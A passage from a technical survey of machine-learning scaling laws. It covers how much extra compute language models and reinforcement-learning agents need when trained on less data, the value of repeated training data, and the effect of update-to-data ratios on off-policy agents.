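Nobody has trained a model near the floor, and there is direct evidence that the formula fails before that point. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch excluded five of the 245 runs from their fit, the ones with the least data for their size, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Some of the larger models among these had losses up to 70 percent higher than models with similar compute, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A run that matched Chinchilla with a quarter of its data would have about a third of a token per parameter, which is in this range, so the predicted 3.7-fold rise in compute is probably too low. The half-data run, at 4.1 tokens per parameter, is well outside that range.

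Putting the five runs back into the fit doesn't repair the formula. It raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and makes it much less certain. The floor moves from 14 to 16 percent, and the extra compute needed to halve the data, starting from the compute-optimal point, goes from 26 to 30 percent. (The figure of 22 percent for Chinchilla is a little lower because Chinchilla had slightly more data than the optimum.)

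A more basic doubt is whether the penalties should be added at all. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, points out that adding them assumes model size and data don't interact, whereas in Kaplan's law they did. If they do interact, the formula will be most wrong where a developer has pushed the trade furthest. Videau and colleagues found this pattern in their grids of runs, where the additive formula was accurate in the middle but wrong by several percent where model size and data were most out of balance.

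When they put back the outer exponent, k, its value came out between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two main grids, where 1 would mean no interaction. As in the 2020 law, the loss stays fixed whenever the sum of the two penalties does, so the method for working out the trade carries over unchanged, floor formula included. Only the exponents differ. Using their fitted exponents, the trade looks like this for each grid, starting from the compute-optimal point:

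| Training runs | Form of the law | Compute needed with half the data | Data floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, Epoch's fit | Additive | 1.26 | 14% |
| Farseer, a public grid of 404 runs | Additive | 1.16 | 7% |
| Farseer | With interaction | 1.25 | 13% |
| Meta's own grid of 134 runs | Additive | 1.23 | 12% |
| Meta's own grid | With interaction | 1.98 | 37% |

On both grids, allowing for the interaction increases the compute needed to save data and the minimum amount of data required. The change is modest on Farseer's grid but large on Meta's, where halving the data doubles the compute and every model needs at least 37 percent of the compute-optimal data. The version with the interaction also predicts better on Meta's grid, with an average error of 0.7 percent on runs larger than any used to fit it, compared with 5.2 percent for the additive version.

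It is hard to say which row applies to a new model. On the original Chinchilla measurements the interaction was weak, with k around 0.77, and adding it barely improved the predictions. Videau and colleagues suspect that tuning differences explain part of this, since they set the learning rate and batch size separately for every run and Hoffmann's team used a different procedure. The training text also differed. Meta trained its grid of models on 60 percent web pages, 30 percent code and 10 percent mathematics.

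An independent group has since found support for the interaction. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, carefully tuning the learning rate and batch size for each combination. Laws with an interaction worked particularly well for models with far too little or far too much data. The models are small, but the agreement makes it less likely that the effect is specific to Meta's setup.

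For a language model that sees each token once, a developer can probably use a quarter less data than is compute-optimal with little extra compute. Halving the data takes 16 to 100 percent more compute, with most fits giving about 25 percent. Estimates for much larger data savings rely on formulas that researchers have tested poorly or found to fail.

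## Training repeatedly on the same data, 2023 to 2026

The Chinchilla law describes models that see each token once, so under it a developer can make up for a shortage of text only by enlarging the model. But a developer can also train on the same text repeatedly. Each complete pass through the text is an epoch. Let D be the number of unique tokens and T the number the model processes, counting repeats.

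### The effective-data formula

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much the extra passes help. They trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on parts of C4, a public collection of web text. Some runs made as many as 1,500 passes. In one set of experiments, they fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of passes. The smallest amount, 100 million tokens, is roughly how much web text is left in Basque or Punjabi after filtering. In another set, they kept model size and compute the same and replaced more and more of the fresh text with repeats.

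Repeating the training data a few times barely reduced performance. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks showed no significant difference up to about four passes, but they dropped with many more. Models with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 20.9 after one pass, 19.2 after 14 passes and 14.1 after 44, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

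To turn this into a law, the team supposed that each pass over a token is worth a fixed fraction of the pass before. Adding up the passes gives an amount of effective data, the fresh text that would have done the same job:

D_eff = D × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant that sets how fast repeats lose value. The fitted value of R\* was 15.4, so each pass is worth about 6 percent less than the one before. D_eff replaces D in the Chinchilla law.

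Suppose that a developer has 350 billion tokens, a quarter of Chinchilla's data, and makes four passes. R is 3, so e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and 15.4 × (1 − 0.823) is 2.73. The effective data come to 350 billion × 3.73, or 1.3 trillion tokens. The model processes 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla did, and gets 93 percent of the benefit. The same calculation for other numbers of passes gives:

| Passes | Effective data, as a multiple of unique data | Value of the last pass, relative to fresh data |
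|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 16.1 | 0.02 |
| unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that repetition brings meaningful gains up to about 16 passes and very little afterwards.

They discounted parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique data in the same way, with a constant of 5.3, so extra parameters lose value faster than extra passes do. With both discounts and the team's constants for C4, a developer with half of Chinchilla's data could match its loss with about 1.07 times the compute by making just over two passes. With a quarter of the data, it would take about 1.4 times the compute and nearly six passes. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, using a larger model and a single pass would take 1.22 times the compute with half the data and 3.7 times with a quarter. The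 two laws come from different text, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeating text saves data with much less extra compute than enlarging the model does.

### When extra passes raise the loss

The 2023 formula predicts that more passes can stop helping but can never hurt. But in Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs with 100 million unique tokens, the loss was lowest at about 20 to 60 times the compute-optimal model size and number of passes for that much text, and rose beyond that. The formula also badly underestimated the loss of models trained for 44 passes. The team removed most runs of this kind before fitting the formula. They argued that a developer can avoid the harm by stopping early or using a smaller model, and that better regularization (methods that discourage memorising) would probably prevent it.

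Later researchers objected that the formula leaves out the harm repetition can cause. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, and the loss began to rise after enough passes. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with single passes over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with the higher loss. No value of R\* can reproduce that result, because effective data in the formula never fall below D.

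Stopping early doesn't fully answer the objection, because a developer who relies on a law without overfitting may also choose the wrong model size. Lovelace and colleagues showed this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P × R × N/D

Repeated tokens count in full in the data penalty, but each extra pass also adds overfitting, and adds more when the model has many parameters per unique token. P is the one new constant. The team then gave three laws the same task, to choose the best run with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and trained all three choices. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better:

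| Law used to choose the run | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty, version with four constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised training smaller models for more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced that advice to the starting constants, which came from DeepMind's runs and explained only 71 percent of the variation in the Muennighoff team's single-pass results. When the constants were refit to those results, they explained 99 percent of the variation, the discount on extra parameters almost disappeared, and the two analyses agreed.

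### Separating unique data from training length

Bryant and Liu designed a law for any kind of supervised learning, with separate terms for model size, unique data and training length:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that gives every possible answer the same probability, which is 10.4 for a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The loss rises from E towards L₀ as h grows. The three parts of h are penalties for too small a model, too little training, and overfitting. When h is small and each token appears once, the law is nearly the Chinchilla law with an extra overfitting term.

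The amount of unique data affects only the overfitting term, and training length affects only the undertraining term. More passes therefore shrink the undertraining penalty towards zero but leave overfitting unchanged. To reduce overfitting, a developer needs more unique data or a smaller model. Bryant and Liu object that the 2023 formula has no overfitting term, so under it a larger model never does worse.

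Extra passes never raise the loss in this law either, but here it is because Bryant and Liu record the lowest loss at any point in a run, as if the developer had stopped training there. Lovelace and colleagues record the loss at the end, which includes some harm from repetition that the lowest loss leaves out.

Bryant and Liu ran their own tests in four settings:

- simple networks labelling handwritten digits, with as few as 10 training images
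- image networks sorting small pictures into 100 classes
- networks predicting the pressure of a fluid in a porous material, a standard physics problem
- transformers learning from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories

They also refitted the law to five published sets of language-model runs. They ran two tests on each of the nine datasets, holding back roughly a tenth of the runs and predicting them from the rest. One test held back the runs with the most compute, and the other held back those with the most unique data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of the 18 tests, beating the best of five earlier formulas by a median factor of 1.5.

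One of the two losses matters for repeated text. On the TinyStories runs with the most compute, the new law was typically off by about 20 percent and the 2023 formula by about 8 percent, but on the 2023 team's own runs the new law was off by about 6 percent and the 2023 formula by about 9 percent. The models in the four new settings were small, with at most 74 million parameters, and the fitted overfitting penalty there hardly depended on model size. Most of the evidence that large models overfit more on text comes from the other studies.

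### New data or more passes

With this law, a developer can decide how to divide money between collecting data and training longer. The total spending is the price of an example times D, plus the price of a FLOP times the compute. At the best split, the last dollar lowers the loss equally whether it goes to a larger model, more examples or more training. It follows that

(spending on data) / (spending on compute) = (δ × overfitting penalty) / (β × undertraining penalty)

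If overfitting is the larger problem, most of the money should go to new data, and if undertraining is, most should go to compute. Bryant and Liu worked out an illustration for one fixed budget at several data prices:

| Price of one example, in FLOPs | Model size | Unique examples | Passes | Share spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
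| 10¹² (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| 10¹³ (expert labels or simulations) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% |

As examples get more expensive, the developer buys fewer and makes more passes over them, but still ends up spending most of the budget on data. The model shrinks because a large one would overfit the smaller dataset. The loss rises from 2.14 in the top row to 2.66 in the bottom row.

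The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers, because Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration and did not fit them to runs. The figure of 1,250 passes also depends on a law in which extra passes never hurt, but ordinary language models usually start to do worse long before that many passes.

### How far repetition helps

Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text directly. At each of five model sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, they trained single-pass models on various amounts of fresh text, then found how much fresh text gave the same loss as each repeated run. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after four or five passes when the model processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.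 The 2023 formula predicts this drop only at about 25 passes.

The best number of passes also depends on model size. Chai and Xiong found that, with the amount of unique text fixed, the best number dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. It barely changed when the amount of unique text grew with the model. This explains some apparently conflicting advice in earlier work, where researchers had held different things constant.

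For 500 million unique tokens, the fitted law gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data. Beyond that point, using more compute for a larger model or more passes raises the loss.

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) reached a similar conclusion about large models by keeping the idea of effective data but letting its ceiling vary. With their constants, repetition can make a dataset worth at most about five times its size to a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, compared with 16.4 times in the 2023 formula. The ceiling is lower still for larger models. They estimate that the rule of four passes holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, though their largest model had 600 million.

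The two groups disagree about whether repeats become more or less valuable as tokens per parameter increase. Qin and colleagues found that repeats become less valuable, but inferred this by working backwards from a fitted law. Chai and Xiong tried that method on their own runs and got no consistent trend, because small errors in the loss become large errors in the estimated amount of data. Their direct measurements, which show repeats gaining value, are therefore better evidence.

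The spacing of the repeats also affects the loss. In Chai and Xiong's runs, replaying each chunk of text several times in a row gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading the same repeats across the run. Five well-spread passes over four unique tokens per parameter give a loss only about 0.02 higher than an equally long run on fresh text.

Several changes to training raise the limit on how many times data can usefully be repeated. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that making it ten times stronger cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent. The stronger decay also raised the loss of single-pass runs, so it helped only when compute was plentiful relative to data.

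Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden words in any order. The hidden words change on each pass, so the model sees a different version of the text each time. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, used fits to 21,345 training runs to estimate that a 10-billion-parameter model of this kind could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss rose. The loss still fell and then rose as the number of passes increased.

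Repetition can even beat new data when an already trained model is fine-tuned for a narrower skill. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that several passes over a small set of long reasoning examples could do better than one pass over a larger set for the same compute.

If reusing an agent's stored experience worked like training repeatedly on a fixed body of text, the first few reuses would help nearly as much as new interactions. Further reuse would then stop helping and start to make the agent worse, and the gains would run out sooner for a larger network.

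## The first scaling laws for reinforcement learning, 2021 to 2023

The first studies of scaling laws in reinforcement learning used two-player board games, because those games have a smooth measure of skill, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has ten times the playing strength and should score about ten of every eleven points.

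The agents were versions of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves for a position and estimates who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through many continuations. The network then trains on the finished games.

### Playing strength and compute

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero agents on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On boards from 3 to 9 cells wide, the best Elo rating rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. For a fixed amount of compute, performance fell predictably as the board grew, so Jones could forecast results on larger boards from experiments on small ones.

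Neumann and Gros (2022) added model size as a variable in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. With ample training, playing strength grew as model size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. When they used the best network size for each compute budget, strength grew as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. Together, these results predict that the best model size should grow as compute to the power of about 0.62 (0.55 divided by 0.88), and the best agents they trained followed that prediction closely. This exponent lies between the two found for language models, 0.50 by Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.73 by Kaplan and colleagues.

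Larger networks also played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. Extra compute could therefore replace some of the agent's experience, as it can replace some of a language model's text. In AlphaZero, however, most of the compute goes to collecting experience. The program searched 300 continuations for every move, and its network made about 2,000 predictions for every training calculation, so Neumann and Gros left the compute for training updates out of their totals. They thought the data savings would matter more in fields such as robotics, where collecting experience is expensive.

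In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that ratings in Oware and Checkers rose with model size up to a point, and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings got higher ratings, so these agents hadn't reached perfect play. In both games, many lines of play lead to a small set of endings, so endgame positions appear unusually often in the training data. The larger networks became better at judging those positions and worse at judging early positions, which matter more. These results don't fit a law in which a larger network always needs less data.

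### Compute in training and compute in play

Jones also found that an agent can make up for less training by searching more positions before each move. Each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* replicated and extended the Hex experiments. For weak agents, ten times the training compute cut the search needed by a factor of about 40. For strong agents, 40 times the training compute cut it by a factor of only about 13. At perfect play the trade-off disappeared, because the strongest agents needed both a well-trained network and a deep search.

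This exchange moves compute from training to use, whereas trading data for compute happens entirely during training. The two can conflict, because a larger model saves data in training but takes more compute each time it runs. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied language models that make many attempts at each question. With a fixed amount of compute for the attempts, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters.

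### Measuring performance in compute

Most RL tasks have no opponent and therefore no Elo rating. Performance is usually measured by the return, which can rise quickly in one stage of training and slowly in the next, as it does in StarPilot. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in units of compute.

An agent's intrinsic performance is the least compute that any network in a family needs to reach the agent's average return. The networks in the family differ only in size and train in the same way. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large network reach an average return of 10 after 3, 1 and 4 units of compute. Every agent with a return of 10 then has an intrinsic performance of 1, whatever its size and however long it trained. The same gain in return raises intrinsic performance more where the game is harder. If a return of 20 takes at least 2 units and a return of 30 takes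 at least 20, going from 10 to 20 doubles intrinsic performance, and going from 20 to 30 multiplies it by ten.

Intrinsic performance ranks agents in the same order as return, and agents with equal returns have equal intrinsic performance. Fixed-performance curves are therefore the same under either measure, so researchers can use either to study the trade-off between data and compute. But intrinsic performance can't predict scores, because the best agent for a given compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget by definition, whatever its return. Zheng and colleagues made this objection in 2026, when they returned to StarPilot with a different measure.

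Finding the least compute needed to reach every possible return would require training a very large number of networks. Hilton and colleagues instead assumed a law relating intrinsic performance to model size and interactions, and fitted its constants together with the increasing function that best converts returns into intrinsic performance.

This procedure makes a good fit easier to get, since the program can adjust the conversion curve to suit the law. But the same curve has to work for every network size, so adjusting it can't remove the differences between them. Two of the environments also had independent measures of performance. In the game CoinRun, the agent either collects a coin and scores 10 or fails and scores 0, and its ratio of failures to successes fell roughly as a power of compute. In Dota 2, a game between players, the researchers used a rating similar to Elo. In both cases,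 the same form of law roughly held when the independent measure replaced intrinsic performance. Other forms may also be suitable. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a different formula that also extrapolates the StarPilot learning curves accurately.

### The law and the experiments

The law for intrinsic performance I is

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

N is the number of parameters, and E is the number of environment interactions (in the Chinchilla law, E was the unavoidable loss). This is essentially Kaplan's law with I^(−β) in place of the loss. The two terms are the penalties for too small a network and too little experience.

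The law appears to have five constants, but only three are free. Suppose that we count compute as N times E. On the best runs, I equals compute, so I = N × E. On those runs each penalty is also a fixed share of the total, which means that N grows as I^(β/α_N) and E grows as I^(β/α_E). Their product can equal I only if the two exponents add up to 1, so

1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E

A similar argument ties E_c to N_c.

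Hilton and colleagues tested the law in three settings:

- **Procgen**, a set of video games with computer-generated levels. They used CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode. The networks ranged from about 19,000 to 9.9 million parameters, and each trained for 200 million interactions.
- **Dota 2**, in a version with one player on each side. The networks ranged from 512 to 134 million parameters and trained for 13.6 billion to 82.6 billion interactions.
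- **MNIST**, a toy task in which the agent sees a handwritten digit at each step and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Training lasted about 34 million steps.

All the agents learned on-policy, with variants of proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. In Dota 2 and MNIST, the agents trained on each interaction once. The Procgen agents used an extension of PPO that made one pass to improve the policy and then six more passes over the same data, mainly to improve the network's predictions of future reward. This reuse was the same for every network, so extra compute could save data only through a larger model.

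A Dota 2 agent used 8 FLOPs per parameter for each interaction: 2 to choose the action, 2 to process the interaction again during training and 4 to compute the update. A StarPilot agent used about 2,100, partly because of its convolutional design and partly because of the extra passes.

Batch size changed during the Procgen and MNIST runs. In Procgen, it grew from 1,024 interactions to 131,072, because small batches use data more efficiently early in training, when the critical batch size is low. Without this growth, the law would have needed the same batch-size correction that Kaplan and colleagues made to their law for training steps.

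The law fitted all three settings once Hilton and colleagues excluded the start of training, which for Procgen was the first 3 million interactions.

### The data floor for an agent

The law has the same structure as the Chinchilla law, so the same argument gives the data floor. On the best runs, the two penalties satisfy

α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_E × (E_c / E)^α_E

The floor, as a fraction of the compute-optimal interactions, is therefore

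E_floor / E_optimal = (α_N / (α_N + α_E))^(1/α_E)

For StarPilot in hard mode, the fitted exponents are α_N = 0.453 and α_E = 0.533. The fraction in brackets is 0.459, and raising it to the power 1/0.533 gives a floor of about 23 percent. For Dota 2, with exponents of 0.186 and 0.593, the floor is 9 percent.

The table gives the same calculation for the other Procgen games and for two versions of the MNIST task. The two versions differ in horizon, a setting that determines how far back the algorithm spreads credit for a reward. The table also gives the compute needed to reach the same performance with half the compute-optimal number of interactions, and the exponent relating the best model size to compute. The Procgen rows come from networks that differ in width.

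| Task | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Data floor | Compute needed with half the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.46 | 26% | 1.47 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.43 | 38% | 1.97 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.65 | 17% | 1.37 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.54 | 23% | 1.44 |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.40 | 23% | 1.38 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.42 | 21% | 1.33 |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 9% | 1.27 |
| MNIST, horizon 1 | 0.80 | 22% | 1.64 |
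| MNIST, horizon 256 | 0.66 | 21% | 1.45 |
| Language, Epoch's fit to the Chinchilla runs | 0.51 | 14% | 1.26 |

Training an agent to the same performance with half the interactions takes 27 to 97 percent more compute. Fits for language models gave 16 to 100 percent, so the trade-off looks similar for moderate reductions in data. The games differ sharply for larger reductions. Using a quarter of the interactions takes about 3.9 times the compute in Dota 2 and roughly 90 times in StarPilot's hard mode, where a quarter is only just above the minimum needed however much compute is used. It is impossible in both modes of CoinRun.

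These floors are much less certain than the one for language models. Hilton and colleagues also ran the Procgen games with networks that varied in number of layers instead of width. The exponents from those depth experiments give a floor of 42 percent for StarPilot's easy mode, compared with 17 percent from the width experiments. The depth experiments used fewer network sizes and gave noisier fits, which may explain some of the difference. Fitting CoinRun's easy mode to the ratio of failures to successes, instead of to intrinsic performance, raises its floor from 26 percent to 47 percent. The Dota 2 floor varies less, from 7 to 9 percent across the four versions of the fit that the researchers published, though all four use the same runs.

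### An infinitely wide StarPilot network

Hilton and colleagues extrapolated the learning curve for StarPilot's hard mode to a network of infinite width. They estimated that such a network would match the final performance of their largest network in about half the interactions, which is still far more practice than a person needs.

Unlimited compute would save only about half of the largest network's interactions because that network already used far fewer than the compute-optimal network with the same performance. The largest network had 9.9 million parameters and trained for 200 million interactions. The fitted constants imply that the compute-optimal network would have about 2.4 million parameters and train for about 460 million interactions. The largest network therefore used 57 percent fewer interactions, for about 1.8 times the compute. An infinitely wide network would need about 107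 million interactions, or 23 percent of the compute-optimal number, which is the floor calculated above.

Both ends of this comparison are extrapolations, because no StarPilot agent in the study trained for 460 million interactions and an infinitely wide network cannot be trained. The study has measurements for the region between them, where the largest networks trained.

### Similar exponents, very different coefficients

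The best model size for a given amount of compute grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.40 and 0.65 in the Procgen width experiments, between 0.66 and 0.80 in MNIST, and about 0.76 in Dota 2. The exponent depended mostly on the domain. Within Procgen, the easy and hard modes of a game tended to have more similar exponents than different games did, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to the modes looking almost the same on the screen. Neither mode had consistently higher exponents. The researchers suggest that people call a game easy when a near-perfect score takes little compute, even if the last few points take much more, while the scaling law depends only on the compute.

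The coefficients vary far more. With a budget of 8.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, the fitted equations give these best choices:

| Task | Best model size | Data at that size |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, horizon 1 | 10 million parameters | 36 million digits |
| Language, using Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.5 | 8.5 million parameters | 170 million tokens |
| StarPilot, hard | 115,000 parameters | 35 million interactions |
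| Dota 2 | 24,000 parameters | 45 billion interactions |

The best Dota 2 network is about 400 times smaller than the best MNIST network and trains on more than 1,000 times as many examples. The language row is an extrapolation to a budget far smaller than any Hoffmann and colleagues tested. Still, Hilton and colleagues found that, except on MNIST, the best RL model for a given budget was consistently smaller than the best model for generating text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

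One cause is the way researchers measure size, since a parameter count makes StarPilot's convolutional network look smaller than it is. Hilton and colleagues' depth and width experiments disagreed about the best model size when they counted parameters, but agreed much better when they counted the FLOPs needed to process one observation. They think FLOPs may be the better measure for networks with very different designs. The choice of measure can't explain the gap between MNIST and Dota 2, however, because a Dota 2 agent uses fewer FLOPs per parameter than an MNIST agent.

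### What a longer horizon does

Hilton and colleagues suspected that much of the variation comes from how long an agent must wait to find out whether an action was good. A Dota 2 player may not see the benefit of a move until much later, after many other actions have also affected the result. They studied the effect in MNIST, where they could control it exactly.

In the MNIST task, each digit is independent of the ones before it, so a guess affects only its own reward. The researchers made the task artificially harder by having the algorithm give each guess credit for later rewards as well, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. They set

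γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon. With h = 1, γ is 0 and each guess gets credit only for its own reward. With h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and a guess also gets credit for hundreds of later rewards that it had nothing to do with.

Those later rewards are pure noise. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the noise has a variance of γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …, multiplied by the variance of a single reward. The series adds up to γ²/(1 − γ²), and substituting the formula for γ turns this into

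¼ × (h + 1/h − 2)

The noise is zero at a horizon of 1, 31.5 times the variance of a single reward at a horizon of 128, and 63.5 times that variance at 256. For long horizons, doubling the horizon roughly doubles the noise.

Each update also contains noise that doesn't depend on the horizon, because a batch is only a sample of the task. The total variance is therefore a constant plus a term proportional to h. Averaging over more data can offset this variance, but the batch must grow in proportion to it. The number of interactions needed to reach a given performance should therefore also be a constant plus a term proportional to h.

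To test this, Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network needed to label 99 percent of digits correctly, at horizons from 1 to 256. Plotted against the horizon, the counts lay close to a straight line. The fit was worse for larger networks and short horizons, and at very short horizons the count fell as the horizon grew. The researchers suspect that a poorly chosen training setting, such as the learning rate schedule, caused these deviations.

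If the horizon-dependent part dominates, a longer horizon multiplies the interactions needed at every model size by about the same factor. The exponents and the floor as a fraction of the compute-optimal data then stay the same, so a long-horizon task would offer the same percentage savings. The floor in actual interactions, however, would rise in proportion to the horizon.

The toy task doesn't establish that horizons explain the gap between real tasks. According to the fitted equations, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 256 only roughly quadrupled the compute at which a network of half a million parameters is the best choice. The exponent also fell from 0.80 to 0.66, although Hilton and colleagues think this was partly a measurement problem, because the larger networks hadn't trained for long enough at long horizons. More importantly, labelling MNIST digits requires no exploration, whereas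 in most games an agent has to find a rewarding sequence of actions before it can learn from it.

### When the environment takes compute

So far the compute has covered only the agent's network. To include the environment, Hilton and colleagues add a constant N_e, the size of a network that would take as much compute per interaction. The total is then proportional to

(N + N_e) × E

Making the network 1 percent larger now raises the total by less than 1 percent, because the environment's share doesn't change. Collecting 1 percent more experience still raises the total by 1 percent. The balance on the best runs becomes

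(1 + N_e / N) × α_N × (N_c / N)^α_N = α_E × (E_c / E)^α_E

Counting the game's compute shifts the best choice towards a larger network and fewer interactions. Suppose that, in StarPilot's hard mode, each step of the game took as much compute as a network 2.3 times the size that would otherwise be best. The way to reach the same performance with the least total compute would then be to use a network of that larger size and collect 55 percent as many interactions. Total compute, including the game's, would be 23 percent lower than with the original network. As the game takes more compute, the best choice moves closer to the data floor.

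Hilton and colleagues conclude from this that, as a rule of thumb, it is usually wasteful to train a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment, unless the budget is very small. Once the network is much larger than N_e, the environment's compute becomes negligible and the best model size grows with compute at the same rate as before. The rule applies to agents that learn from scratch, as all of theirs did.

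### How reliable the measurements are

Hilton and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from the exact values of their constants. One reason is the learning-rate problem that Hoffmann and colleagues had found in Kaplan's work. Hilton and colleagues also took results from intermediate points of single long runs, because RL schedules are difficult to tune and a separate run for every budget would have taken too much compute. They looked for a schedule that worked well at many budgets but were not sure this was enough.

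The exponents also change during training. The researchers fitted the law separately to the early, middle and late periods of MNIST training, and α_E was much lower in the first two, especially at short horizons. They used the late period for their main results because the learning curves reached the line of best runs only then. The games may have the same problem to a lesser degree.

RL learning curves are also noisy, and the team ran each Procgen agent with three random seeds and each Dota 2 agent with only one. They chose the three Procgen games partly because their curves were less noisy than most, so the law may fit other games less well. They also never tuned the balance between network width and depth.

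Their qualitative findings are better supported. The law fits in three quite different domains, across network sizes that differ by a factor of several hundred in Procgen and far more in Dota 2. Larger networks also consistently reach a given performance with fewer interactions. But every agent of a given kind reused its data the same number of times, so the study can't show how much experience an agent could save by making more updates on the same data.

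## Reusing an agent's experience, 2020 to 2024

An off-policy agent, unlike Hilton and colleagues' on-policy agents, can also save data by making more updates on its stored experience. Until about 2020, though, extra updates often ruined the agent's performance.

### Learning from the network's own predictions

The off-policy agents in these studies train a value network, which takes in a situation and a possible action and estimates the discounted sum of rewards that will follow. In a game with a few buttons, the agent can choose the action with the highest estimate. A simulated robot can move its joints in infinitely many ways, so a second network, the actor, learns to output actions with high estimates. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a widely used algorithm of this kind.

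Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the value network without waiting for the episode to end. After each step, the training program calculates a target for the network's last estimate:

target = r + γ × (highest estimate for the next situation)

Here r is the reward the agent just received and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a StarPilot network estimated the value of firing at 6. The agent fires and destroys an enemy for a reward of 1, and the network's highest estimate for the new picture is 5.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5.5, or about 6.4, so the update moves the estimate from 6 towards 6.4. The reward was observed, but the 5.5 is the network's own estimate. Many agents take that estimate from a target network, a copy that changes slowly, so that the targets don't jump with every update.

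The formula uses only a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation, so the agent can learn from old records as well as new ones. It stores these records in its replay buffer, and each update uses a random batch of them. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing agent, made one update for every four interactions, a UTD ratio of 0.25. SAC makes one update per interaction.

Each update passes information about a reward back by only one step, so an agent needs many updates to learn what its stored experience implies. In principle, a higher UTD ratio should therefore let the agent learn more from the same interactions, much as a language model learns more from extra passes over the same text.

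### Why more updates made agents worse

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, trained SAC on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, at several UTD ratios. Performance improved slightly at ratios of 5 and 10 but was much worse at 20. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw a steadier decline on ten simulated control tasks, with a million interactions per task. The average score fell from 500 at a ratio of 1 to 301 at 32 and 39 at 256.

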